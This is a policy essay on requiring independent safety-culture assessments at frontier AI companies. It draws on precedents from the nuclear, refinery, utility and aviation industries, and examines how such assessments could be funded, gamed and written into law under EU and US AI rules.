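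The auditors would also need oversight. Brundage et al. propose a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors for serious violations and withdraw accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Repeating a culture assessment would work less well, because employees may answer differently the second time. The overseer could instead give another team the original evidence, with names removed, and see whether that team reached the same conclusions.

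Manheim and colleagues also propose a standards board, and they want audits to cover a company's management and culture. They prefer standards that change as AI does, since a company can learn to satisfy a fixed checklist. They insist that auditors report failures the company has since corrected. For example, if managers stop punishing critics once an assessor arrives, the assessor should still report the earlier punishment.

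Manheim and colleagues would separate finding facts from deciding what to do about them. A financial auditor may discover that a company is insolvent, but she does not close it down. A culture assessor would probably face less pressure from the company and find it easier to talk to staff if she only reported her findings and left release decisions to the regulator.

### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for each company to hire and pay its own assessor, as companies do with financial auditors. A rule that payment cannot depend on the result helps, but the assessor still knows that she may lose the next contract if her report is harsh. Koivula and Tlaie note that Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud.

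One proposal is for frontier AI companies to pay into a pooled fund. Each would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies on 2025 figures. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and replace any assessor who had worked with one company for a set period. The proposal also calls for a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

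This would be more than enough to pay for culture assessments. If the 18 assessors in the earlier example cost $400,000 each per year, including travel and overheads, the total for all nine companies would be $7.2 million, which a single large company's contribution would cover.

The fund's main weakness is that companies can choose whether to pay. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring its founding members together and provide the initial funding, but a company that disliked its report could later reduce its contribution or leave. A compulsory levy would prevent this, because the law would set the amount and a company would owe it whatever the assessor wrote. The body that spends the money would still need protection from the companies, which might lobby to run it.

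The state could pay assessors from general taxation instead. This would remove the commercial tie, but taxpayers would pay to supervise some very rich companies, and a government could cut the budget after an embarrassing report. Stein and colleagues suggest combining public money with industry fees.

Insurers could also serve as assessors, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they have little reason to pay for assessing risks they refuse to cover, and Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that the global, systemic nature of AI risks makes them hard to insure.

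Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence about which arrangement works best, and do not recommend one. Stein's group cites a rare experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that the source of payment made the difference, and pollution readings are easier to recheck than judgements about culture. Still, the experiment supports having someone other than the company choose and pay the assessor.

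Even an independent assessor with secure funding can be of no use if her instructions are too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Whoever appoints a culture assessor should therefore also decide what she examines, because otherwise a company could limit her to its written policies.

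## Industries where such assessments were required

Officials have required companies in several industries to undergo outside assessments of their safety culture, on very different terms. At one American nuclear plant, the assessor's ratings were a factor in deciding whether a reactor could restart. In California, an electric utility only has to agree to act on the findings.

### The Millstone nuclear plant

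By the end of March 1996, all three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut were out of service, two of them because of faults in safety equipment. That June the NRC ruled that none could restart without its commissioners' permission. Workers had complained for years that managers punished people who reported safety problems. In October, the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) required the owner to write a plan for handling employees' concerns, and to hire an independent organisation to oversee it, before any reactor restarted.

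The company's own studies since 1991 had repeatedly found that managers tended to punish employees who raised concerns, but the company had not carried out the studies' recommendations effectively.

The owner proposed and hired the assessor, Little Harbor Consultants, but the NRC had to approve it. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, reports that NRC staff interviewed each team member by telephone and asked both firms to certify under oath that the assessors were financially independent. The order gave the team unrestricted access to the site and required it to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit a report before the regulator saw it.

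Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, drawn from every department. It combined the interviews with observation and reviews of the company's programmes, and graded Millstone on 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. The grades ran from red (significant weakness) through three shades of yellow to green (world class). The order set no pass mark, but Little Harbor considered red and the lowest yellow unacceptable for a restart. NRC staff relied heavily on these grades but also made their own evaluation.

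One early result was misleading. In August 1997 Little Harbor told the commissioners that 100 per cent of the workers it had interviewed were willing to raise safety concerns. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that this implied they would all go to the company. The NRC replied that the figure included people who might go to the regulator instead. This distinction mattered most because staff at the plant distrusted their managers.

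Little Harbor presented about 111 recommendations at public meetings. By April 1998 the company had responded to all but four. The assessors had fully accepted 43 of the responses and were still evaluating 40. They also investigated particular disputes. In the summer of 1997, for example, managers took action against two contractors who worked on valves, then decided the action was wrong and reversed it. The company then set up a board of senior managers to review disciplinary decisions before they took effect.

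The statistics were harder to interpret. Workers took 96 concerns to the company's own programme in 1996 and 199 in 1997, while allegations to the NRC hardly changed, at 71 and 74. The company's share of the total rose from 57 to 73 per cent, which suggests growing trust. However, the 74 allegations to the NRC were still the most for any American nuclear site that year. The company also reported that the number of areas with a troubled working environment had fallen from 33 to nine, but Callan notes that it had changed its criteria for counting these areas, so the number might no longer be a useful indicator.

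The commissioners let the first reactor restart in June 1998. Seven months later, in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, Travers (1999) recommended ending the oversight, although he still saw "some fragility" in the plant's programmes. In *Commissioner Merrifield's Comments on SECY-99-010*, Merrifield (1999) voted to end it, partly because the company planned further independent audits.

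The company wanted Little Harbor to carry out some of those audits, but the firm's contract had a cooling-off clause that barred it from working for the owner for 12 months after the order closed. Travers did not object to dropping the clause, since the firm had been suitably critical and local people trusted it. That was reasonable in this case, but such a clause no longer protects an assessor who expects it to be dropped.

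Millstone probably did become a better place to report a problem, but the assessment was only one of the pressures on its owner. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), the NRC imposed a then-record fine of $2.1 million, and paying for repairs without any income from the reactors nearly bankrupted the parent company. Almost any owner in that position would have tried to satisfy the regulator. The company also expanded the office that handled employees' concerns from three or four people to about 25.

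### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Boric acid had leaked through small cracks for a long time and corroded the metal. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), concluded that its managers had focused on production and done only the minimum that regulations required.

FENOC promised an independent evaluation of the culture at Davis-Besse as part of its plan to restart the plant. The consultants surveyed 661 of the 830 permanent staff, conducted 88 interviews and made more than 50 observations of meetings and work. *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (Performance, Safety, and Health Associates, 2003) used five characteristics of a good safety culture, much like the IAEA's, and found that they were "not yet clearly evident". Many of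 those interviewed, including some at the highest level, confused safety culture with the freedom to raise concerns. The consultants pointed out that a plant can have that freedom without having a safety culture.

In November 2003 FENOC declared the plant ready. NRC inspectors then found problems that the company had missed, "most notably in safety culture", according to the NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2004). The NRC also noted that in a staff survey that November, several key groups had answered some questions more negatively than in March, though it thought the company's measures had improved the culture overall.

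The order, issued on 8 March 2004, required FENOC to hire outside organisations to assess operations, engineering, the correction of faults, and safety culture every year for five years. FENOC chose the assessors, but had to name them to the NRC 90 days in advance and submit the results, with any plans for acting on them, within 45 days after each assessment. The order did not set a score that FENOC had to reach. The NRC approved the restart on the same day, in *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), so the yearly assessments could not delay it.

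Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC reviewed 20 of these assessments and concluded in September 2009 that FENOC had met the order's conditions. Assessing four subjects a year for five years would produce 20. But the conditions only required FENOC to hold the assessments and report on them, which a company with a mediocre culture could do. The NRC's own inspectors checked for new signs of weakness. The NRC had also kept the plant under a special oversight panel after the restart, with an extra resident inspector, so it is hard to say how much the assessments added.

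Even a simple survey result is hard to judge without a pass mark. In one survey, 70 per cent of Davis-Besse's workforce felt free to raise concerns with management. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* compared this with a survey of the NRC's own staff, 69 per cent of whom were willing to use its formal procedures for dissent. The questions differ, but the comparison makes it harder for the NRC to call 70 per cent a failure.

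### BP's American refineries

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured about 180 people. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents but cannot issue orders, urged BP that August to commission an independent review of its safety culture. BP agreed and paid for an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. The panel reported in January 2007.

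The panel examined all five of BP's American refineries, not only the one where the explosion happened. It visited the sites, interviewed staff from hourly workers to corporate managers, and ran a survey that drew more than 7,000 responses. The survey asked about process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions rather than falls and cuts. Answers differed widely between refineries. Cherry Point in Washington state had the strongest process safety culture, and Texas City and Toledo, in Ohio, had the weakest. Managers also tended to give more positive answers than the people who operated and maintained the equipment.

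The panel's best-known finding was that BP executives had mistaken an improving personal injury rate for a sign that process safety was acceptable. The injury rate did not measure process safety, and the panel found material deficiencies in process safety at all five refineries. An AI developer could make the same mistake by taking a fall in offensive chatbot answers as evidence that it was managing catastrophic risks well.

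BP accepted the panel's ten recommendations but did not have to reach any score. One recommendation was to appoint an independent monitor for at least five years, and BP chose a member of the panel for the job. In October 2009 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, proposed a fine of $87.4 million for Texas City, a record at the time, partly because BP had not corrected hazards it had agreed to correct after the explosion there. BP contested the findings and later settled. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which was working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. The panel had reviewed only refineries, so the accident does not prove that its work failed, but it suggests that lessons from one part of a large company may not reach another.

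Texas City also had a culture assessment before the explosion. In late 2004 the refinery's manager hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, which surveyed more than 1,000 employees and interviewed over 100. In January 2005 Telos reported that it had never seen a site where the notion "I could die today" was so real for so many hourly workers. The explosion came two months later. The warning was right, but nobody was required to act on it, and even if someone had been, two months was too short to change the habits of a large refinery.

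### California's electric utilities

California's system is the closest precedent for the AI proposal. Its assessments recur whether or not a company has had an accident, and how the company responds to them affects how much money it could lose.

The history of California's requirement began with one utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). In 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. In 2015 the California Public Utilities Commission opened an investigation into the company's safety culture, and its consultant, NorthStar, reported in May 2017 that PG&E lacked a comprehensive company-wide safety strategy. In November 2018 a worn hook on one of PG&E's old transmission towers broke, and the falling line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. Later that month, a year and a half after NorthStar's report, the commission formally ordered PG&E to carry out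 the report's recommendations. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

The legislature passed Assembly Bill 1054 that July. It created a fund of about $21 billion to help pay for fires that utilities cause, financed by the companies' shareholders and their customers. It also provided for two kinds of culture assessment:

- A state wildfire safety regulator, now called the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, assesses each electric utility every year.
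- The Public Utilities Commission must have an independent third party assess each utility at least once every five years. The utility may not pass the cost on to its customers.

The annual assessments concentrate on wildfire work. For the first round, in 2021, the regulator hired the consultancy DEKRA, which surveyed employees and contractors who do this work, asked managers to assess their own organisation, and interviewed staff. The regulator published a report on each company. Some findings covered matters that few people would associate with wildfire safety, such as the danger crews faced from angry members of the public. This supports asking the workforce, since an engineer at head office might never hear about such dangers.

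A utility needs a yearly safety certificate to get the law's full financial protection. The certificate has several conditions, including an approved wildfire plan, a safety committee on the board, and executive pay that depends partly on safety. The utility must also be in "good standing", which it can establish by agreeing to implement the findings of its latest culture assessment. It must then report on its progress every quarter.

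When a utility asks to recover the cost of a fire from its customers, it must normally prove to regulators that it acted reasonably. If it held a certificate when the fire started, regulators presume that it acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt. If they decide that it acted unreasonably, the certificate limits what it must repay to the fund over three years to 20 per cent of the shareholders' investment in its power lines and related equipment. The limit does not apply if the company consciously disregarded people's safety.

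Suppose shareholders have $20 billion invested in a utility's network, and the utility's carelessness starts a fire that costs the fund $10 billion. The company could owe the full amount, but a certificate would cap its repayment at $4 billion, saving it up to $6 billion. Executives therefore have a strong reason to sign a promise to improve rather than risk losing the certificate.

Because a utility loses nothing from a bad report, it has little reason to coach its staff before a survey or argue over every finding. Employees can criticise the company without fearing that they will cost it billions. But a utility with a poor culture gets the same protection as one with an excellent culture, provided that both accept the findings. The quarterly reports show whether a company has held the training it promised, but are less likely to show whether anyone behaves differently.

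The certificate can also look like an endorsement. California's state auditor reported in March 2022 that the regulator had approved utilities' wildfire plans despite serious deficiencies, and an approved plan is one of the conditions for a certificate. The Los Angeles Times reported that Southern California Edison had received its latest certificate less than a month before the Eaton Fire of January 2025, which killed 19 people. The company's equipment soon came under suspicion, and Edison acknowledged that one of its disused lines might have been involved. Although a certificate is not a prediction that a company won't start a fire, people who lost their homes may reasonably ask why it should limit what the company pays.

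It is hard to tell whether the assessments have improved the utilities' cultures. Since 2019 the companies have also insulated or buried many lines, cut back trees, installed faster circuit breakers and shut off power in high winds. Any of these would reduce fires even if attitudes stayed the same. The number of fires also depends on how dry and windy the year is. Power lines start many small fires every year, so researchers could test whether utilities, or districts within one utility, with better survey results later start fewer.

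The incentive would not transfer directly to AI. California's courts can make a utility pay for damage from a fire its equipment starts, even if the utility was not negligent, so protection from that liability is extremely valuable. AI developers face no comparable rule, so a certificate that reduced their liability would be worth much less to them.

### The expert panel on Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to convene a panel to review safety culture at manufacturers that certify parts of their own aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The FAA announced the 24 members in January 2023. They came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions, engine makers and universities, and one member had lost his sister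 in the second crash.

The panel spent about a year on the work. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, considered seven surveys, and held over 250 interviews at six company sites. Its February 2024 report has 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel's main finding was a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and everyone else at the company. Executives said the company had made safety its first value, and they could point to new policies, training and a channel for reporting problems. Many employees did not know how these were supposed to work or doubted that they worked. Some were unsure whether reports would stay confidential. The panel also thought that managers could still retaliate against the Boeing employees who check aircraft for the FAA, although a reorganisation had reduced the opportunity to do so.

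The executives had launched the programmes and heard about them in every presentation, and they may have assumed that workers on the factory floor had heard the same. The disconnect therefore does not prove that the executives were lying.

Events then supported the experts' findings. On 5 January 2024, while they were finishing their report, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight, because Boeing's workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. The experts did not investigate the incident, but wrote that quality problems which emerged during their review had increased their concern. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations in the months around the incident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured one of the people who check aircraft for the FAA to approve a plane that did not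 meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

The Act set no score for Boeing to reach. The panel asked Boeing to produce a plan within six months but could not compel it to do so. The pressure came from the FAA, which after the blowout limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build and demanded a plan within 90 days. The FAA raised the limit from 38 to 42 a month in October 2025, citing its own safety reviews of the production lines. The production limit therefore explains any improvement at Boeing at least as well as the panel does.

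### Comparing the cases

| Case | What prompted it | Who chose the assessor | Score to reach | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone, 1996 | Retaliation against staff; faults at the plant | Company proposed and paid, NRC approved | Yes, set by the assessor | Reactors could not restart |
| Davis-Besse, 2004 | Corroded reactor head | Company chose and paid, and told the NRC | No | NRC inspections and special oversight |
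| BP refineries, 2005–07 | Explosion that killed 15 | BP, which also paid | No | Publicity; later, fines |
| California utilities, from 2019 | Fires, including one that killed 85 | State regulators | No, only agreement to act | Financial protection for certificate holders |
| Boeing, 2020–24 | Two crashes that killed 346 | FAA, under an act of Congress | No | Limit on production |

Outsiders found problems that companies had missed. The NRC saw weaknesses in the culture at Davis-Besse after the plant's owner had declared it ready, and employees told the Boeing panel things that executives apparently had not heard. At Millstone and Texas City, earlier assessments had identified the problems, but the companies lacked a reason to act. The NRC gave Millstone's owner a reason by ordering that the reactors stay shut. The cases therefore provide stronger support for requiring assessments when someone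 with power over the company receives the results.

These cases are much weaker evidence that assessments improve a culture. The evidence of improvement is strongest for Millstone, but even there it came largely from the company and from a firm judging the response to its own recommendations. At every company in the table, managers were also responding to fines, lawsuits, new rules or lost income, and many had new bosses. No regulator left a similar company unassessed for comparison.

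The timing of assessments also makes their effect hard to judge. Regulators mostly step in when things look worst, so some recovery would usually follow even if the assessment achieved nothing. For example, if a company's culture score drifts between 3.4 and 4.0 for reasons that nobody controls, and a regulator steps in after a 3.4, the next score will probably be higher anyway.

The survey may change what it measures. In *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process*, Carroll describes a voluntary survey of 130 engineers at another American nuclear plant in 1996. His team regarded the questionnaire as an intervention, because employees would take it as a signal of what managers cared about and watch how managers responded. The team also thought that a single survey was inherently ambiguous without an earlier one for comparison. For example, 85 per cent of respondents agreed that too many people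 at the plant worried about being blamed for mistakes. Carroll asks whether that indicates a culture of blame, a culture of worry or simply too many mistakes.

### Acting before a disaster

Most of these requirements came after people died, and the one at Davis-Besse followed a serious near miss. Millstone comes closest to an exception, since the NRC acted on retaliation and faults before they caused an accident. A requirement for AI developers would come before the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

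Required assessments would be harder to enforce if AI developers had to undergo them before any catastrophe. After the Texas City explosion, BP could hardly deny that it had a problem. A developer that has never caused a catastrophe can say that its record is perfect, and a regulator who delays its product because of interviews and a survey will have no accident to cite in defense of the delay. An assessor working before any accident would also lack the kind of investigation reports from which the consultants at Davis-Besse learned where to look.

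Assessing early also has advantages. Staff can speak before lawyers advise everyone to say as little as possible, and hindsight cannot distort the findings because nobody yet knows which decisions will turn out badly. Carroll's survey was an early assessment. A vice president at the plant had noticed that some engineers were reluctant to speak up, and he knew that Millstone had shut down partly because managers there had harassed people who did. He wanted to find out whether the same thing was happening in his own department, which suggests that a strict order can also prompt companies it does not cover to assess themselves.

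## How a requirement could be written, and what AI law now asks

The vice president in Carroll's study ordered a survey to find out whether his engineers were afraid to speak up. A company that needs a score of 3.5 before it can release a model mostly wants to reach that score. This difference threatens the fourth premise of the argument for a requirement, that making a good result a condition of building or releasing models improves the culture and not only its appearance.

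Requiring assessments could improve a developer's safety culture. A manager who knows that an assessor will read the minutes has a reason to answer an objection properly, and a tester who wants a release delayed can point out how the decision will look in the next report. If the company also promotes managers who handle warnings well, its habits may change over several years. But changing habits might delay a release by months, so a company may instead coach staff on how to answer the assessor's questionnaire, which takes only an afternoon.

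People have manipulated other high-stakes measurements, even when they had far less at stake than an AI company waiting to release a product. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated in 2003 that teachers or administrators cheated on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year, and that they cheated more when more depended on the results. In 2008 a recording emerged of staff in Kingston University's psychology department urging students to inflate their answers in Britain's national student survey. The staff said employers would think less of the students' degrees if the university did badly.

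Removing the consequences of a bad result is not a solution either. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants companies to be required to fix the deficiencies that testers find, so that evaluations do not become a "checkbox exercise". More serious consequences give a company more reason both to improve and to cheat, so a lot depends on which duty the law attaches them to.

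### Five forms of duty

A law could impose any of five duties on a developer, or combine several of them.

| Duty | What it gives a regulator | How a company can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a self-assessment | A public statement to compare with later events | Write in generalities and omit bad news |
| Submit to an independent assessment | An outsider's findings | Pick a lenient assessor, narrow the scope, ignore the report |
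| Publish the result | Pressure from staff, customers and investors | Redact heavily and argue over the wording |
| Act on the findings | A list of promises to check | Hold training sessions and rewrite policies |
| Reach a pass mark to train or deploy | Power to stop a company without proving that a particular model is dangerous | Coach staff, choose respondents, retake the assessment |

Requiring companies to assess themselves would cost the least and could start at once. The main value of a self-assessment is that employees can contradict it, and a state can sue over a deceptive public statement. Companies therefore have a reason to write statements too vague to be false. A law could prevent some of this by requiring figures, such as the survey's response rate, the number of objections managers overruled, and the age of the oldest unresolved warning.

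An independent assessment is harder to keep vague, but the company may do nothing with it. The owner of Davis-Besse, for example, only had to hold yearly assessments and report on them. Publishing an assessment puts more pressure on the company to act, particularly in AI, where researchers are scarce and can easily move to a company with a better report. But it also gives managers a reason to contest every criticism, and staff may say less if they expect newspapers to quote them.

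A company that has a duty to act on the findings, as California's electric utilities do, has little reason to coach employees on their answers. But it can satisfy a recommendation without changing much. If the assessor recommends that managers take warnings more seriously, the company can just run a course on it. A better recommendation would be something the assessor can check, such as a written decision by a named executive within 30 days of every warning about a dangerous capability.

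Only a pass mark lets a regulator stop a launch because of the company's culture alone. Requiring companies to pass before training would also cover models they build only for internal use. But it would make errors more expensive, since a company that failed unfairly might have to leave a data centre idle.

### A pass mark of 3.5

Suppose the pass mark is 3.5 on a five-point scale and the assessment's measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.15. A company with a true score of 3.4 should fail, but it passes if the error adds at least 0.1, or 0.67 standard deviations, which happens about 25 per cent of the time.

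Now suppose that managers coach the staff and raise the average answer by 0.2, which takes only one employee in five answering 4 instead of 3. The company's expected score becomes 3.6, and it passes about 75 per cent of the time.

More careful measurement makes the problem worse. Averaging two independent assessments would cut the standard deviation to about 0.11. Without coaching, the company's chance of passing would fall from 25 to 17 per cent, but with coaching it would rise from 75 to 83 per cent, because the assessors would be measuring the coached answers more precisely.

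The regulator could raise the pass mark to 3.7 to allow for coaching, which would bring the coached company's chance of passing back to 25 per cent. But an honest company with a true score of 3.6 has the same expected score as the coached one, so its chance would also fall from 75 to 25 per cent. No pass mark can separate these two companies, and the honest one would have a strong reason to start coaching.

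Retakes also help weak companies pass. If the errors are independent, a company with a true score of 3.4 that coaches nobody has a 25 per cent chance of passing each attempt and a 58 per cent chance of passing at least one of three (1 − 0.75³). A law that allowed retakes would have to average the attempts or count all of them.

A regulator could avoid much of this by basing refusals on conduct instead of a score. For example, the law could forbid a release if the company had punished someone for reporting a danger, withheld a failed test from the people deciding on the release, or obstructed the assessor. Managers can't change these facts by coaching staff, and a court can review the evidence. The regulator would still use the survey to decide where to look. However, a company could avoid all three kinds of misconduct and still have a timid, hurried culture, which would lead only to recommendations.

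### Three ways to distort a score

Coaching is hard to define, because a manager who reminds staff how to report a concern is both giving them useful information and preparing them for a question about it. An assessor can ask about particular events instead of attitudes and check the answers against records, but this takes much longer than counting ticked boxes. She can change the questions each year so that nobody can rehearse them, but then she can't compare the results with last year's, and the new questions may not have been validated. She can also ask staff whether anyone suggested how they should answer. This takes almost no effort, though thoroughly coached staff may say no.

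A company can also raise its score by influencing who responds. Suppose 20 per cent of staff are worried and give an average answer of 2.2, while the rest average 3.7. The true average is 3.4 (0.2 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 3.7). If managers send the survey during the testing team's busiest week and worried staff make up only 10 per cent of respondents, the average rises to 3.55 and the company passes, although nobody has lied. To prevent this, the assessor can draw the sample from the payroll, choose the dates and follow up with people who do not reply. The company then has to hand over personal data, and the survey takes longer.

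The most difficult distortion comes from employees who own shares in the company. They may lose money if a bad score delays a release, so they have a reason to answer favorably even without pressure from managers. Anonymity does not remove this incentive, because a bad score could still reduce the value of their shares. An assessor can give more weight to records and to former employees who have sold their shares, but former employees know less about current practice.

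When employees are afraid to answer honestly, a method called randomised response is a partial remedy. Each employee privately tosses a coin before answering whether a manager has ever discouraged them from reporting a safety problem. Those who get heads say yes regardless, and those who get tails tell the truth, so nobody can be certain what an individual yes means. If 62 per cent say yes, about 50 points come from the heads. The other 12 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 24 per cent. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question that everyone answers honestly. With 400 respondents, the margin of error is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the direct question.

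### Vagueness

American courts can strike down a law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a duty to have a good safety culture does not specify what a manager must do. A regulator could also use such a law to punish companies it disliked for other reasons.

European Union law already includes binding rules on safety culture. In 2021 the European Commission added a chapter on food safety culture to the EU's hygiene law, according to *Guidelines on food safety culture* from FoodDrinkEurope, the food industry's trade association. Food businesses must maintain an appropriate food safety culture and provide evidence of it. The law divides the concept into parts such as management's commitment, awareness of hazards, open communication and sufficient resources, and adjusts the duty to the size of the business. Rail operators in the EU must have a strategy for continually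 improving their safety culture. The EU Agency for Railways' *Introduction to the European Railway Safety Culture Model* (2020) includes an appendix on how railway legislation covers safety culture.

These rules partly meet the objection by turning culture into a list of duties that an inspector can check. But an inspector who checks for training records and a communication plan may never find out whether anyone dares to stop the production line. The food rule is close to the option in *Affirmative safety* that lets a company supply its own evidence, and it does not require an independent assessment or a score.

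### Interference with management

The other legal objection is that a regulator who judges culture ends up judging whom a company promotes, how it runs meetings and what it rewards. Managers, who know the business and answer for its results, normally decide these things.

In June 2011 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put its nine traits of a good safety culture into a policy statement, which it cannot enforce, instead of a binding rule. It reasoned that the organisations doing the regulated work bear the primary responsibility for safety, and that a regulator can monitor their performance for signs of a weak culture but should leave them to monitor their own values. The commission also acknowledged how much these organisations differed. The statement covers everyone from reactor operators to hospitals that use radioactive material, and a detailed rule that suited one might not have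 suited another.

The NRC's decision is weaker support for leaving AI companies alone than it first appears. The NRC has a binding rule against retaliation, and it issued binding orders when the culture at Millstone and Davis-Besse seemed dangerous. It also had inspectors based at every nuclear power plant and the power to shut a reactor, so plant owners had good reason to take its policy statement seriously. A similar statement to AI developers would have much less enforcement power behind it. The argument from diversity hardly applies either, because a rule for frontier developers would cover perhaps a dozen companies.

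Banking shows that a regulator can grade managers without running the bank. American bank examiners rate each bank's management from 1 to 5, as one of six components of an overall rating, and a poor rating can bring closer supervision and limits on expansion. Bankers complain, with some justification, that the management rating is subjective. An AI law could interfere even less by letting the regulator demand a result, such as prompt answers to warnings, and leaving the company to choose how to achieve it.

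### The European code

Among major AI rules, the closest to a safety culture requirement is in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which offers providers of the most capable general-purpose models one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. In the part of the code on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture".

The chapter lists seven example indicators. One is that anonymous surveys show staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know which channels to use, and are familiar with the company's safety framework. Others are that leaders set the right tone, staff can challenge decisions, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the company acts on internal reports.

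These are only examples, so a signatory does not have to run a survey. The chapter does not require a signatory that runs one to have an outsider conduct it, reach a set response rate or pass mark, or publish it. One indicator is that the company does not retaliate against people who give information to the authorities, but this wording would not cover someone who spoke only to a private assessor.

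Outsiders have a larger role in testing models. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called mandatory outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting. They wanted it by default, with an exemption only if a company could not find a qualified assessor within four weeks. Under the final text, a company that uses no independent evaluator for its model tests must justify this to the EU's AI Office. For the company's risk management, which includes its culture, the chapter calls for external assurance only "as appropriate".

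A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may use other ways to show that they comply with the Act, and that the Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026, including by requesting information or recalling models. The code sets no specific consequence for a poor risk culture. But signatories must keep records of key decisions about systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request, so the office could study some of the evidence a culture assessor would want.

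### State laws in America

California's SB 53, which protects some whistleblowers at AI companies, also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must describe their internal governance and any use of outside assessors, and they can be fined for breaking their own framework or misleading the public. The law doesn't mention safety culture or require an outsider to assess it.

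New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach. Schwab notes in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that a developer satisfies the Act equally well with rigorous evaluators or with "cursory tick-box consultants". She adds that punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks rewards those that promise little. A developer would be legally bound to hold a yearly independent culture assessment only if it had written one into its framework. A State Assembly bill, posted on the New York State Senate's website, would add third-party verifiers to the law, but their task would be to check whether a developer follows its own framework.

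Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes it as closely related to the laws in California and New York.

Two other California bills concern the assessors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, but would not have required developers to hire one. Either bill could help create a profession of assessors, but neither was designed to require culture assessments.

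Other states have started more cautiously. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot of a scheme for licensed private verifiers in May 2026, and Virginia ordered a study of such a scheme, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes these schemes.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena reported in September that the bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

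The bill would require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor would also examine internal controls, including whether the company has given its senior safety staff real power. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. This organisation would judge whether the company's framework, monitoring and "governance policies and practices" adequately control catastrophic risk, and report at least every six months.

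Several terms would suit a culture assessment well. The verifier would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would have to describe any material limits on that access. It would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, as the assessor at Millstone did. The company would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days, and a government official could rule on whether the redactions went too far. But the company would choose its own licensed verifier, so it could still look for a friendly one.

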